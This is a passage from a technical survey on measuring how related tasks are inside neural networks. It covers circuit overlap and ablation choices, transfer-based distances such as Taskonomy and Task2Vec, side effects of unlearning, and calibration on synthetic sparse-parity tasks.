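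The effects can also be asymmetric because the two circuits sit at different depths. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) amplifies neurons instead of ablating them. Amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 lowered the fluency of generated poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, but amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 did not meaningfully affect arithmetic. A change in layer 8 passes through every later layer, whereas the arithmetic is already finished by layer 21. Ablating an early circuit could similarly damage many tasks even if it doesn't contain their circuits.

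Ablating each circuit until its own task is damaged by a fixed amount can make the rows of the table more comparable. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) studies tasks that the model learns from examples in the prompt. It ablates a task's most important features until faithfulness on that task falls to 0.3, then tests the other tasks. The damage spread mainly between closely related tasks, such as translation into different languages.

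### Circuits that damage every task

A task's circuit may matter only because every task needs it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage
- the easy and hard versions of the ARC science questions

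They used five models with between 2 and 4 billion weights: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one of Qwen3.

For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the top 10% of units. The task's circuit was every unit that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They did this once with components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

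They also scored the units in two ways. The first, EAP-IG, is the version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. The second, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the same difference in activation by a modified gradient. The modification changes how the signal passes back through the network's nonlinear steps, to bring the estimate closer to the effect of real patching.

Finally, they set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. Two of their measures are

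reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit − average accuracy lost from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

A third measure compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random control, which has the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks, all from outside the circuit. The table gives the extra damage as a fraction of the intact network's accuracy.

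| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap | Extra damage compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

The same components recur across examples of a task, but they aren't specific to that task. On average, ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating a task's own neurons, by contrast, does far more damage than ablating another task's neurons, but the task's own neurons make up only a small part of the circuit for any one example.

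Li and Subramani also divided each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the parts unique to each circuit. For this test, they kept only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the part unique to one task's circuit generally damaged other tasks at least as much as that task. But ablating the part unique to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

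The near-zero gap for components may come from ablating too much of the model. At 10% of components, the circuits in the Gemma models contain most of the MLP blocks. Setting that many blocks to zero probably ruins any task, and if two ablations both reduce accuracy to its minimum, the gap is zero whatever the circuits contain. When Li and Subramani kept only 1% of components in the circuit, addition's circuit was specific in most models, which gives this explanation some support.

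A related problem is that controls can't always match the circuit's component types. In Llama-3.2-3B, addition's circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a control. The extra damage of 0.56 may therefore partly measure the loss of MLP blocks in general. Controls may also need to match by layer. In the OLMo experiment with an 80.5-point drop, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* notes that all the selected heads were in the first layer, where the network processes its input and random ablations also do a lot of damage. The specificity gap doesn't use these controls, so it doesn't have this problem.

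### What the finer units leave out

Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they ablated the 256 features that most examples shared, but ablating the top features for each example separately reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

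This affects any measure of distance between tasks. A researcher who keeps only the units that recur may keep those that handle the template and discard those that do the computation of interest. The researcher could instead ablate the circuit for each single example of A, test the network on examples of B, and average the damage. This requires many more runs, but it doesn't assume that every example uses the same units.

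Features didn't otherwise resolve the conflict between reuse and specificity. In Gemma-2-2B, the average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, both far lower than for components. The main advantage of features was smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Using a dictionary four times as large didn't increase reuse on the three tasks that Li and Subramani tested.

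So components mostly show what all the tasks share, while neurons mostly show how they differ. A tree also needs intermediate levels, and the neuron circuits showed almost none. Their overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair except the two ARC tasks, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56. But six tasks with only one closely related pair are a weak test. Han and colleagues tested many more tasks and found that ablating a task's neurons hurt performance more on tasks in the same domain than on tasks outside it.

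### MLP blocks in the shared core

MLP blocks explain much of the difference between the results for components and those for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, they are about 4% of the components but make up about half of the addition circuit and most of the core shared by all six tasks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits.

High overlap is then almost inevitable. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 22 of them and nothing else, they must share at least 18, so their Jaccard index can't be below 18/26, or 0.69. The usual chance level of about 0.05 for circuits of this size doesn't account for this minimum.

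The many MLP blocks in the core may do general work that every task needs, such as recalling facts or converting tokens into a more useful form. Or different tasks may use different neurons in the same block, without sharing a computation. The low overlap between neuron circuits supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because those circuits leave out most of the neurons that matter on any single example.

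### Two methods, two circuits for one task

Measured by Jaccard index, component circuits differ more between two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, than between tasks, which is a problem for any distance based on circuits. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits have an average index of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. For neurons, the overlap between the two methods' circuits is 0.16.

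Part of the contrast comes from MLP blocks, which raise the 0.56. RelP selects more attention heads in the Gemma models and generally more components from later layers. It may also be less accurate for components, since ablating its circuits does little more damage than ablating the controls. A third possible explanation, which would remain even with perfect scoring, is that a network may contain several circuits that can each perform the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness, and describes it as strong when two of these circuits barely overlap. A low overlap between tasks A and B might then mean only that the method picked a different circuit for each task, although both tasks can use either one.

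Using the same method for every task is therefore essential, but researchers should also check whether a second method ranks the pairs of tasks in the same order. In Li and Subramani's results, part of the order stays the same. The two ARC tasks have consistently high overlap, between 0.76 and 0.96 for components. Under RelP, CopyColors is also close to both ARC tasks, with an overlap between 0.46 and 0.86.

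That last grouping may come from the design of the minimal pairs. For all three tasks, the altered prompt reorders the answer options so that the right answer has a different letter. The pair therefore isolates how the network finds the letter, which is the same problem whether the question is about science or colours.

### Formal and functional language tasks

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain handles language in a network of regions separate from those for reasoning and other kinds of thought. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for the same division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. It distinguishes formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meaning, from functional competence, which is using language to achieve something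 and can require logic, knowledge of the world or keeping track of a situation.

Their five formal tasks were verb agreement, pronoun gender, the choice between "never" and "ever", naming categories, and forming singulars and plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"). The five functional tasks were indirect object identification, tracking which object is in which box, Colored Objects, giving a valid end year, and matching countries with capitals. For each task, they found the smallest circuit of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

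The table gives the median results for different pairs of tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Jaccard index | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal tasks overlap with one another barely more than they do with functional tasks. Clustering the tasks by overlap groups verb agreement, the "never" and "ever" task, and invented words, but then adds the end-year task, which is functional, before the other two formal tasks. Clustering by cross-task faithfulness puts all five formal tasks in one group, separate from every functional task. The division was even clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with components and neurons.

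Both results can hold because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends most on the important ones. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 15, giving a Jaccard index of 15/185, or 0.08. If those 15 connections account for most of the performance on both tasks, each circuit may still perform the other task fairly well. Now suppose they share 60 connections but not the one that brings the input into the first MLP block. The index rises to 60/140, or 0.43, but faithfulness may fall to zero.

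Redundancy would have a similar effect. The circuit for one grammar task might perform a second grammar task through connections that the second task's circuit doesn't include. Its faithfulness on the second task would show that it can perform the task, but not that the intact network uses it that way.

With a faithfulness of 0.11, a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so the evidence for a common grammar mechanism lies in the pattern of scores rather than in how high they are. Circuit size also affects the pattern. Verb agreement's circuit contains 0.71% of the connections on average, compared with 3.00% for Colored Objects, and some of the larger circuits do better on other tasks. But size can't fully explain the pattern, because the box-tracking circuit is large and does poorly on other tasks.

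A circuit for A can also get a higher faithfulness score on B because it happens to omit connections that normally push the model away from the right answer on B. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a threshold other than 85% might change their results.

They tested two explanations for the small overlap between formal and functional tasks. The first was that the functional tasks also require grammar because they are written in English. But sums in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks, close to that of the functional tasks in English. The second was that the tasks share a set of general-purpose parts. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and nearly all the connections common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks, throughout the depth of the network. Removing this "MLP backbone" shrank the circuits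 by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10 and the closest pairs stayed the same, so the backbone didn't determine which tasks looked related in this study.

### What replaces the ablated activation

Both tests depend on the value the researcher substitutes for each activation. For example, a network working on a sum might have one unit whose activation is 10 on every input, one that detects sums, and one that represents the first number.

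| Unit | Normal value | Zero ablation | Mean over other sums | Value on another sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum detector | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First number | 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Zero ablation changes all three units, whereas the other two methods leave the sum detector unchanged. If later layers rely on the constant unit being at 10, setting it to zero can damage every task, even though the unit carries no information about any of them. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) describes how a zero can act as a strong and unusual signal to the parts that receive it. This false damage is likely to affect many tasks at once, which makes them appear to share more computation than they do.

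Zero ablation can also affect which circuits the researcher compares. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required more components than mean ablation to maintain good performance. Larger circuits overlap more by chance and are more likely to perform other tasks.

Mean ablation does not change the constant unit, but it may give other units values that later layers have never received. For example, a unit that is always either 0 or 10 could have an average of 5. Mean ablation can also hide damage when a unit's normal value is close to its average. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges such criticisms but still uses mean ablation. Its circuits did much worse on a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from the training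 data.

Replacing each ablated unit's activation with its activation on another input gives the unit a value it actually takes, but the combination of activations may still be unusual because some come from one input and some from the other.

The ablation method affects measured faithfulness. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically lower faithfulness when activations are replaced with values from swapped inputs than when they are replaced with averages. Faithfulness also changed when connections were ablated instead of components, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average. Cross-task scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies ablate in the same way.

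Li and Subramani's main result doesn't depend on zero ablation. They repeated their experiments, replacing activations with their averages over the tested task's altered prompts instead of with zeros. For EAP-IG, this changed the specificity gap from 0.7 to 1.6 points for components and from 29.4 to 36.1 points for neurons. Across all task pairs, the damage from the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons. But averages over the tested task's prompts preserve any information that only identifies the task, so this check can't rule out that the tasks share the computation that identifies them.

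### Damage that the network repairs

Even when the replacement is well chosen, later parts of the network can compensate for the ablation, as backup units do. Researchers call this self-repair. In the indirect object task, GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the right name to the output, and two later heads that normally lower the score of whichever name the network is about to predict. When *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablates the three copying heads, the two later heads lower the right name's score by less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair.

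*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that many later layers in several models compensate for ablated heads, but it describes this repair as imperfect and noisy, and the amount varies between heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can therefore give the wrong idea of what a component did. If two tasks need the same heads equally but the network can compensate on only one task, a table of cross-task damage will make the tasks look less alike than they are.

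Ablating units together can expose the parts that compensate when others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to identify the backup heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. It scores rankings of the heads, with random guessing at 0.5 and a perfect ranking at 1. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scores 0.60 when zeros replace the head's output, 0.75 with averages and 0.69 with values from other inputs. The paper's method ranks heads by their effect once other heads are already ablated, and it scores at least 0.94 with every type of replacement.

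Self-repair affects cross-task faithfulness less than it affects ablation. In the version with swapped inputs, every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the altered prompt, so a backup head outside the circuit can't compensate. This is another reason to run both tests.

### Reuse as a way to generalize

Li and Subramani also argue that low specificity is a failure only if tasks should have distinct circuits. Training may instead favour operations that serve many tasks, which could be part of how networks generalize. For example, a model may learn a new task from examples in its prompt by applying the same retrieval operations to unfamiliar material. If so, a large shared core is a real property of the network, and a task tree with a thick trunk and short branches would represent it accurately.

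One of the three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B's shared core fits this account. From the last token, it directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. It seems to do the same thing in all three tasks, which is to find the words that matter. But attention shows only where a head reads from, and heads are a small part of the core. Li and Subramani leave the analysis of the core's 14 MLP blocks to future work, so it isn't yet clear whether those blocks also do the same work on every task or contain different neurons for each.

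## Using transfer between tasks as a distance and as a check

A researcher can also measure the distance between two tasks without looking inside the network, by training it on one task and testing it on the other. If training on addition makes subtraction much easier to learn, the two are close. Transfer can occur between tasks that use different units, so it isn't a direct measure of shared computation. But people who train networks want to predict transfer, so it is a useful check on the internal measures.

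### Three distances based on performance

*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* lists three versions, which differ in how the network gets its practice. One uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a smaller dataset. The researcher fine-tunes on task A and then briefly on task B, and compares the result with spending all the steps on B. Dividing by the benefit of the extra steps on B gives a convenient scale:

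fine-tuning distance from A to B = (*L*(A, then B briefly) − *L*(B throughout)) / (*L*(B briefly) − *L*(B throughout))

*L* is the loss on B after the training in brackets. As an example with invented losses, suppose B is subtraction and the brief stage is the last 100 of 1,000 steps.

| Training | Loss on subtraction | Distance to subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps on subtraction | 0.5 | 0 |
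| 900 on addition, 100 on subtraction | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 900 on verb agreement, 100 on subtraction | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 on subtraction only | 1.5 | 1 |
| 900 on poetry, 100 on subtraction | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A distance above 1 means practice on A made B harder to learn. The brief stage lets the network learn B's answer format. It has to stay brief because, with enough training on B, every row would end near 0.5.

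Another version puts the practice in the prompt and leaves the weights alone:

prompting distance from A to B = (accuracy on B after examples of B − accuracy on B after examples of A) / (accuracy on B after examples of B − accuracy on B with no examples)

This takes far less computation, but the examples also indicate which task to do. After several examples like "88, 22: 110", a model will probably add the next pair even if the researcher wants the difference. Addition would then look far from subtraction because the prompt was misleading. Ending the prompt with a few examples of B, as the post suggests, should reduce this problem.

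The last version removes A's data from pre-training:

pre-training distance from A to B = 1 − (loss on B without A's data − loss on B with all data) / (loss on B without B's data − loss on B with all data)

The distance is 0 if removing A's data damages B as much as removing B's own data, and 1 if it does no damage. A task is therefore at distance 0 from itself, unlike in the post's formula. However, B's own data stays in the training set and can make up for the loss of A's. Removing both tasks' data, as the post proposes, avoids this problem but requires a separate training run for every pair, so 20 tasks need 211 networks instead of 21. Either version is practical only for small models.

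### Taskonomy

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) used transfer to map how 26 vision tasks relate, including finding edges, estimating depth and naming the type of room. They collected 4 million pictures of building interiors, with an answer for every task on every picture, so that differences between pictures couldn't explain differences in transfer.

They trained a separate network for each task. Each had an encoder, which turns a picture into a compact table of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into an answer. To measure transfer from task A to task B, they kept A's encoder fixed and trained a new decoder to do B from its output. They used a small decoder and little data so that A would score well only if the information B needs was easy to extract. The full experiment, which included combinations of several source tasks, covered about 3,000 transfers and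 took 47,886 hours of processor time.

The raw losses weren't comparable, because errors in estimating depth and in naming a room are on different scales. Zamir and colleagues therefore compared the sources for each target picture by picture. If one source gives the better answer on 80% of pictures and another on 20%, their ratio is 4. The leading eigenvector of the table of these ratios gives each source a score, and the scores for a target add up to 1. With only these two sources, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. This solves the problem of scale, but the scores don't show how much a source helps, since three sources get 1/3 each whether they are equally useless or equally good.

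Taskonomy built a tree of tasks by clustering them according to which other tasks each one helped. The four resulting groups were two-dimensional tasks, three-dimensional tasks, tasks with a simple geometric answer, and tasks about meaning, such as naming objects. This method avoids averaging the two directions of transfer between a pair of tasks, which can differ. For example, the encoder for surface normals (the direction each surface faces) was a better source for depth than the depth encoder was for normals, although normals are easy to calculate from depth.

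The structure barely changed when Zamir and colleagues varied the size of the networks fourfold and the amount of transfer data sixteenfold. Their ranking of sources had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.857 on a different set of scenes and 0.823 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. In *Neural Taskonomy*, Wang, Tarr and Wehbe used the same encoders to predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures. Grouping the tasks by where in the brain their encoders predicted activity gave similar two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic clusters. The grouping therefore doesn't depend on how Zamir and colleagues scored transfer, though it could still depend on their networks.

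But because those networks are separate, the tree shows only which tasks need similar information about a picture.

### Predicting transfer from representations

Building the Taskonomy tree took thousands of training runs. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, tried to recover the same relations between tasks without further training. They ran 500 pictures through the Taskonomy encoders and applied RSA, which compares how two networks arrange the same items.

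The resulting table of similarities had a correlation of 0.62 with the Taskonomy table, or 0.65 using ranks. The correlation between each task's RSA scores and actual transfer to that task averaged 0.70, or 0.76 using ranks. The source with the highest RSA score transferred best for 7 of 17 tasks and was among the best five for 16. If each task had the 16 others as candidates, random choice would pick one of the best five for about five tasks.

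Nearly all the tasks looked alike in the early layers of the encoders, and the groups emerged only towards the end. RSA gives the same score in both directions, so it can't reproduce the asymmetry between depth and surface normals.

Dwivedi and Roig then tested transfer to a new target, semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel with a kind of object), on a different set of photographs. The encoder trained to classify scenes scored 65.3%, the encoder already trained for segmentation scored 64.9%, and an encoder with random starting weights scored 60.8%. The difference between the top two is too small to mean much, but training on the same task gave no advantage over training on scene classification, which Dwivedi and Roig attribute to the change in the type of picture. A transfer distance between two datasets therefore depends partly on how different their inputs are, even when the task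 is the same.

### Task2Vec

Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, describe each task by how sensitive a network's predictions are to its weights. They start with one network trained on ImageNet and retrain only its last layer for each task. For every other weight *w*, they estimate an entry of the Fisher information:

*F* = average of (rate of change of log *p*(*y*|*x*) with *w*)²

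The average runs over the task's inputs *x* and over labels *y* drawn from the network's own predictions. An entry is large if a small change in the corresponding weight would change the predictions a lot. Averaging the entries within each filter, a group of weights that detects one visual pattern, gives every task a list of the same length.

To compare tasks A and B, they divide each entry in both lists by the sum of the two tasks' entries for the same weight. The distance is 1 minus the cosine between the resulting lists. Rescaling a weight multiplies its entry by the same factor on both tasks, so the division cancels that factor. This avoids the problem that rescaled weights cause for gradient cosines.

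Of the 1,460 tasks, 207 each required identifying species within one biological order, such as rodents. The tree built from the distances matched the biological groups well, and tasks close together in Task2Vec also tended to be close in the taxonomy. Achille and colleagues show this in plots and give no correlation coefficient. The match is weak evidence about the tasks themselves, because related species look alike and average activations alone recovered similar clusters. The clothing tasks were a better test because they used the same pictures with different labels. Average activations put them all in one uninformative cluster, whereas Task2Vec placed recognising jeans close to recognising denim and ripped clothing.

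They also tested whether they could use the distance to choose a good source. For each of 50 species tasks, they picked one of a set of specialised networks and trained a simple classifier on its output. The table gives the increase in error over the best possible choice.

| How the source is chosen | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| At random | 59.5% |
| Smallest symmetric Task2Vec distance | 42.5% |
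| Always the general ImageNet network | 30.2% |
| Smallest asymmetric Task2Vec distance | 10.0% |

Picking the most similar task did worse than always using the same general network. The asymmetric version corrects for this by subtracting a bonus for complex sources:

asymmetric distance from A to B = distance(A, B) − 0.15 × distance(A, trivial task)

The trivial task needs no information from the network. The improvement from 42.5% to 10.0% suggests that transfer depends heavily on how much a source task teaches in general, which has little to do with its relationship to a particular target. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) also used embeddings of this kind to choose a task for intermediate training in language models, and this worked better than ranking datasets by size.

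### Grafting overlap

Grafting looks for the weights that carry what a network learned during fine-tuning. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, and then returned to the original weights. They searched for a small set of weights whose fine-tuned values would restore most of the performance:

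grafted weights = original weights + mask × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

The mask is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Choosing the weights that had changed most was much less effective. The grafting distance between two tasks is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their sets of chosen weights.

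Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa on eight datasets together and found a set of weights for each dataset. The sets overlapped very little, though slightly more when the tasks were similar, such as judging whether a review is positive in two different datasets. But if these sets are as small as those found in models fine-tuned on a single task, two random sets of that size would share only about one weight, so even a small overlap could be well above chance.

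They also tested each set on the other tasks. A set usually helped only its own task and a few similar ones, but some results didn't match how similar the tasks appear. MRPC and QQP are both paraphrase tasks, but although the set for MRPC helped with QQP, the set for QQP didn't help with MRPC. The set for QNLI, a task that matches questions with answers, also helped with QQP. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest this is because both tasks contain questions.

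Grafting covers only what fine-tuning added, so two tasks could rely on the same computation learned in pre-training and still share no grafted weights. The method also depends on the optimizer. With AdamW, a common alternative to the one mainly used, small sets of weights for single tasks existed only if fine-tuning also penalised changes to the weights.

### Does overlap predict transfer in language models?

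In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights on judging sentiment, answering questions and translating, using two datasets for each task. They used attribution patching to pick the 400 most important connections for each dataset, then compared the components those connections link.

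Across 24 pairs, each combining two different kinds of task, more overlap went with more damage to the second task after fine-tuning on the first. Keeping the shared components fixed during fine-tuning prevented part of this damage, which is some evidence that changes to those components caused it. But these pairs can't show whether overlap predicts a benefit between closely related tasks. The altered prompts also hid only the answer for questions but the whole sentence for translation, which could affect the measured overlap.

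The same training can also have opposite effects in two models. In *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), fine-tuning on general conversations lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 16.0 percentage points but raised Falcon-H1-0.5B's by up to 10.9. So transfer measured in one model can't validate overlap measured in another.

### Side effects of unlearning

Unlearning gives the clearest evidence that internal structure matters. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with 254 million weights each on the same Wikipedia articles. They varied the share of training steps in which biology articles could change only a small set of weights, those of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. This share ranged from none of the steps in one model to all of them in another.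 The larger this share, the further apart the final-layer activations for biology and other subjects became.

They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times as large in the ordinary model as in the models with the best separation. With the third, it was 1.3 times as large, a difference within the margin of error.

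Because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, this is better evidence than a correlation. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. The six models also fell into two clusters, so the experiment provides little evidence about small differences in distance. Performance fell more on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science than on those about unrelated subjects, as a task tree would predict. However, the unlearning methods protected the unrelated subjects but not these neighbouring ones.

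Other studies find the same pattern between individual examples. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives it for simple models, where the damage concentrates on examples whose representations are close to those of the forgotten ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) observes it in language models. *GONE* (2026) compares the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones with the least similar quarter, and finds that the probability of the right answer after unlearning differs by 10%. This gap is modest, and some of it may come from wording, which similar facts often share.

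In *UPCORE* (2025), performance after unlearning falls as the activations for the forgotten material become more varied. This variation is another predictor besides distance, and it depends only on the forgotten material, so a researcher should account for it before attributing side effects to the distance between two tasks.

### Transfer without sharing, and sharing without transfer

Transfer can come from surface features that two tasks share. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) trains models on one language and then another, to see whether a preference for rules based on sentence structure carries over. It does when the languages share vocabulary, but the effect almost disappears when they share none. On one set of grammar tests, the effect was 0.144 larger with shared vocabulary than without (credible interval 0.083 to 0.205). Because the transfer depended on shared words, it isn't enough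 to show that the two languages share an abstract grammatical procedure.

Practice can also make later training easier without teaching anything that B uses. For example, it might change the size of the weights so that each step on B has more effect. Controls can help separate these explanations:

| Possible reason for transfer from A to B | Control |
|---|---|
| Same answer format | Train on A with the answers shuffled among the questions |
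| Same vocabulary | Train on a different operation that uses A's words |
| Easier optimization | Train on A, shuffle the resulting changes within each table of weights, then train on B |
| A is useful for nearly everything | Subtract A's average benefit to all tasks |

If a control gives as much transfer as A does, the transfer isn't evidence that A and B share an operation.

It is also a mistake to treat a lack of transfer as evidence that two tasks use separate machinery. In the imaginary network, tripling and copying share a unit, yet a training step on one harms the other. Practice on A also can't improve B if the network already does B perfectly. And as with gradients, opposite effects on different inputs can cancel in the average. The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is therefore more useful for testing whether tasks share weights, provided that practice on an unrelated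 task produces a smaller change.

### When transfer can validate an internal measure

A fair test uses one network and starts from the same checkpoint for both measurements. It also needs tasks at several levels of similarity. The researcher should compute the internal distances first, then correct the transfer distances for sources that help everything and targets that are easy to improve:

corrected distance = distance from A to B − A's average distance to all targets − average distance to B from all sources + average of all distances

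In another invented example, the distance from addition to subtraction is 0.3, addition's average is 0.6, subtraction's average is 0.7 and the overall average is 0.8. The corrected distance is −0.2, so the pair is closer than the averages would predict. If addition's average were 0.3 instead, the corrected distance would be 0.1, and the pair would seem close only because addition helps with tasks in general.

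If the internal distances predict the corrected ones after the controls for format and vocabulary, they are useful for predicting transfer. To show that the shared units are responsible, the researcher also has to intervene, for example by keeping those units fixed during training on A and checking whether the effect on B shrinks. It should shrink more than when the researcher fixes equally many other units of the same type in the same layers.

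A failed test is harder to interpret because the internal measure may be wrong, or it may correctly identify units that both tasks need but that training on A hardly changes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a network whose task structure they already know.

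## Testing a measure on networks whose task tree is known

Nobody knows the true distances between tasks in a large language model. If circuit overlap puts addition close to subtraction and gradients put them far apart, researchers have no known distance to check either measure against. Measures could also agree because they share a bias, such as sensitivity to vocabulary. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by first testing the measures on a small network trained on artificial tasks whose relations they chose.

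### Multitask sparse parity

The usual starting point is multitask sparse parity, which Michaud and colleagues designed to study how networks learn separate skills. Each input is a string of bits. The first few are control bits, and exactly one of them is on, which identifies the subtask. The rest are task bits with random values. Each subtask has its own small set of task bits, and the right answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. For example, if subtask 2 uses task bits 2 and 7, and bit 2 is off and bit 7 is on, the answer is 1 regardless of the other task bits. The input doesn't show which task bits each subtask uses, so the network has to learn this from examples.

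In their main experiments, Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each with three of 100 task bits, and networks with one hidden layer. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* describes the true structure as a tree of depth 1, in which every subtask branches directly off the trunk. A good measure should therefore give about the same distance for every pair of subtasks, so this setup is a useful test of whether a measure finds structure that isn't there. Two random sets of three bits out of 100 share at least one bit about 9% of the time, so the description isn't exact unless the sets are chosen not to overlap.

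The original dataset also contains some subtasks far more often than others. The post recommends equal frequencies for calibration, since otherwise two subtasks might look alike only because the network has learned both well.

### Four ways to build in relations

The post proposes four variants in which some subtasks are closer than others.

| Variant | What each subtask computes | True relation between two subtasks |
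|---|---|---|
| Layer pairs | A sequence of steps, each chosen from two options that are the same for every subtask | Number of steps that differ |
| Binary tree | A sequence of steps in which each choice leads to a new pair of options | Number of first steps in common |
| Joined parities | 1 if two sets of bits both have a parity of 1 | Whether they have a set in common |
| Overlapping parities | The parity of one set of bits | Number of bits in common |

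To see how the first two differ, suppose there are eight task bits and each subtask has two steps. On one branch, the first step computes *p*, the parity of bits 1 and 2, and *q*, the parity of bits 3 and 4. On the other branch, it computes *r*, the parity of bits 5 and 6, and *s*, the parity of bits 7 and 8. The second step combines the branch's two parities.

| Subtask | Binary tree | Layer pairs |
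|---|---|---|
| 00 | *p* and *q* | *p* and *q* |
| 01 | *p* or *q* | *p* or *q* |
| 10 | *r* and not *s* | *r* and *s* |
| 11 | neither *r* nor *s* | *r* or *s* |

In the binary tree, the distance between two tasks is the number of steps left after their shared initial steps. With layer pairs, it is the number of steps that differ, wherever they occur.

| Pair | Distance in the binary tree | Distance with layer pairs |
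|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 |

The last column is the same square as in the two-by-two design for operation and format, which no tree can reproduce. Using both versions tests whether a measure finds a tree only when there is one.

A measure could also pass the tree test without detecting anything inside the network. On random inputs, the right answers to 00 and 01 have a correlation of 1/3, those to 10 and 11 have a correlation of −1/3, and answers from different branches have a correlation of 0. The absolute values of these correlations are enough to recover the tree, so the researcher should check whether the internal measures do better than this baseline. Using parities for the second step as well would remove the correlations, but a parity of parities is the parity of more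 bits, so the network could compute it without doing the first step.

### A calibration protocol

With a dataset of this kind, the test could run as follows:

1. Train about ten networks from different random starting weights (seeds), and keep those that solve every subtask.
2. Compute every measure on every network and convert the results to distances. Do the same for an untrained network and for the correlations between right answers.
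3. For each network, compute the rank correlation between each measure's distances and the true ones.
4. Build a tree from each measure's distances and check whether it has the right branches.
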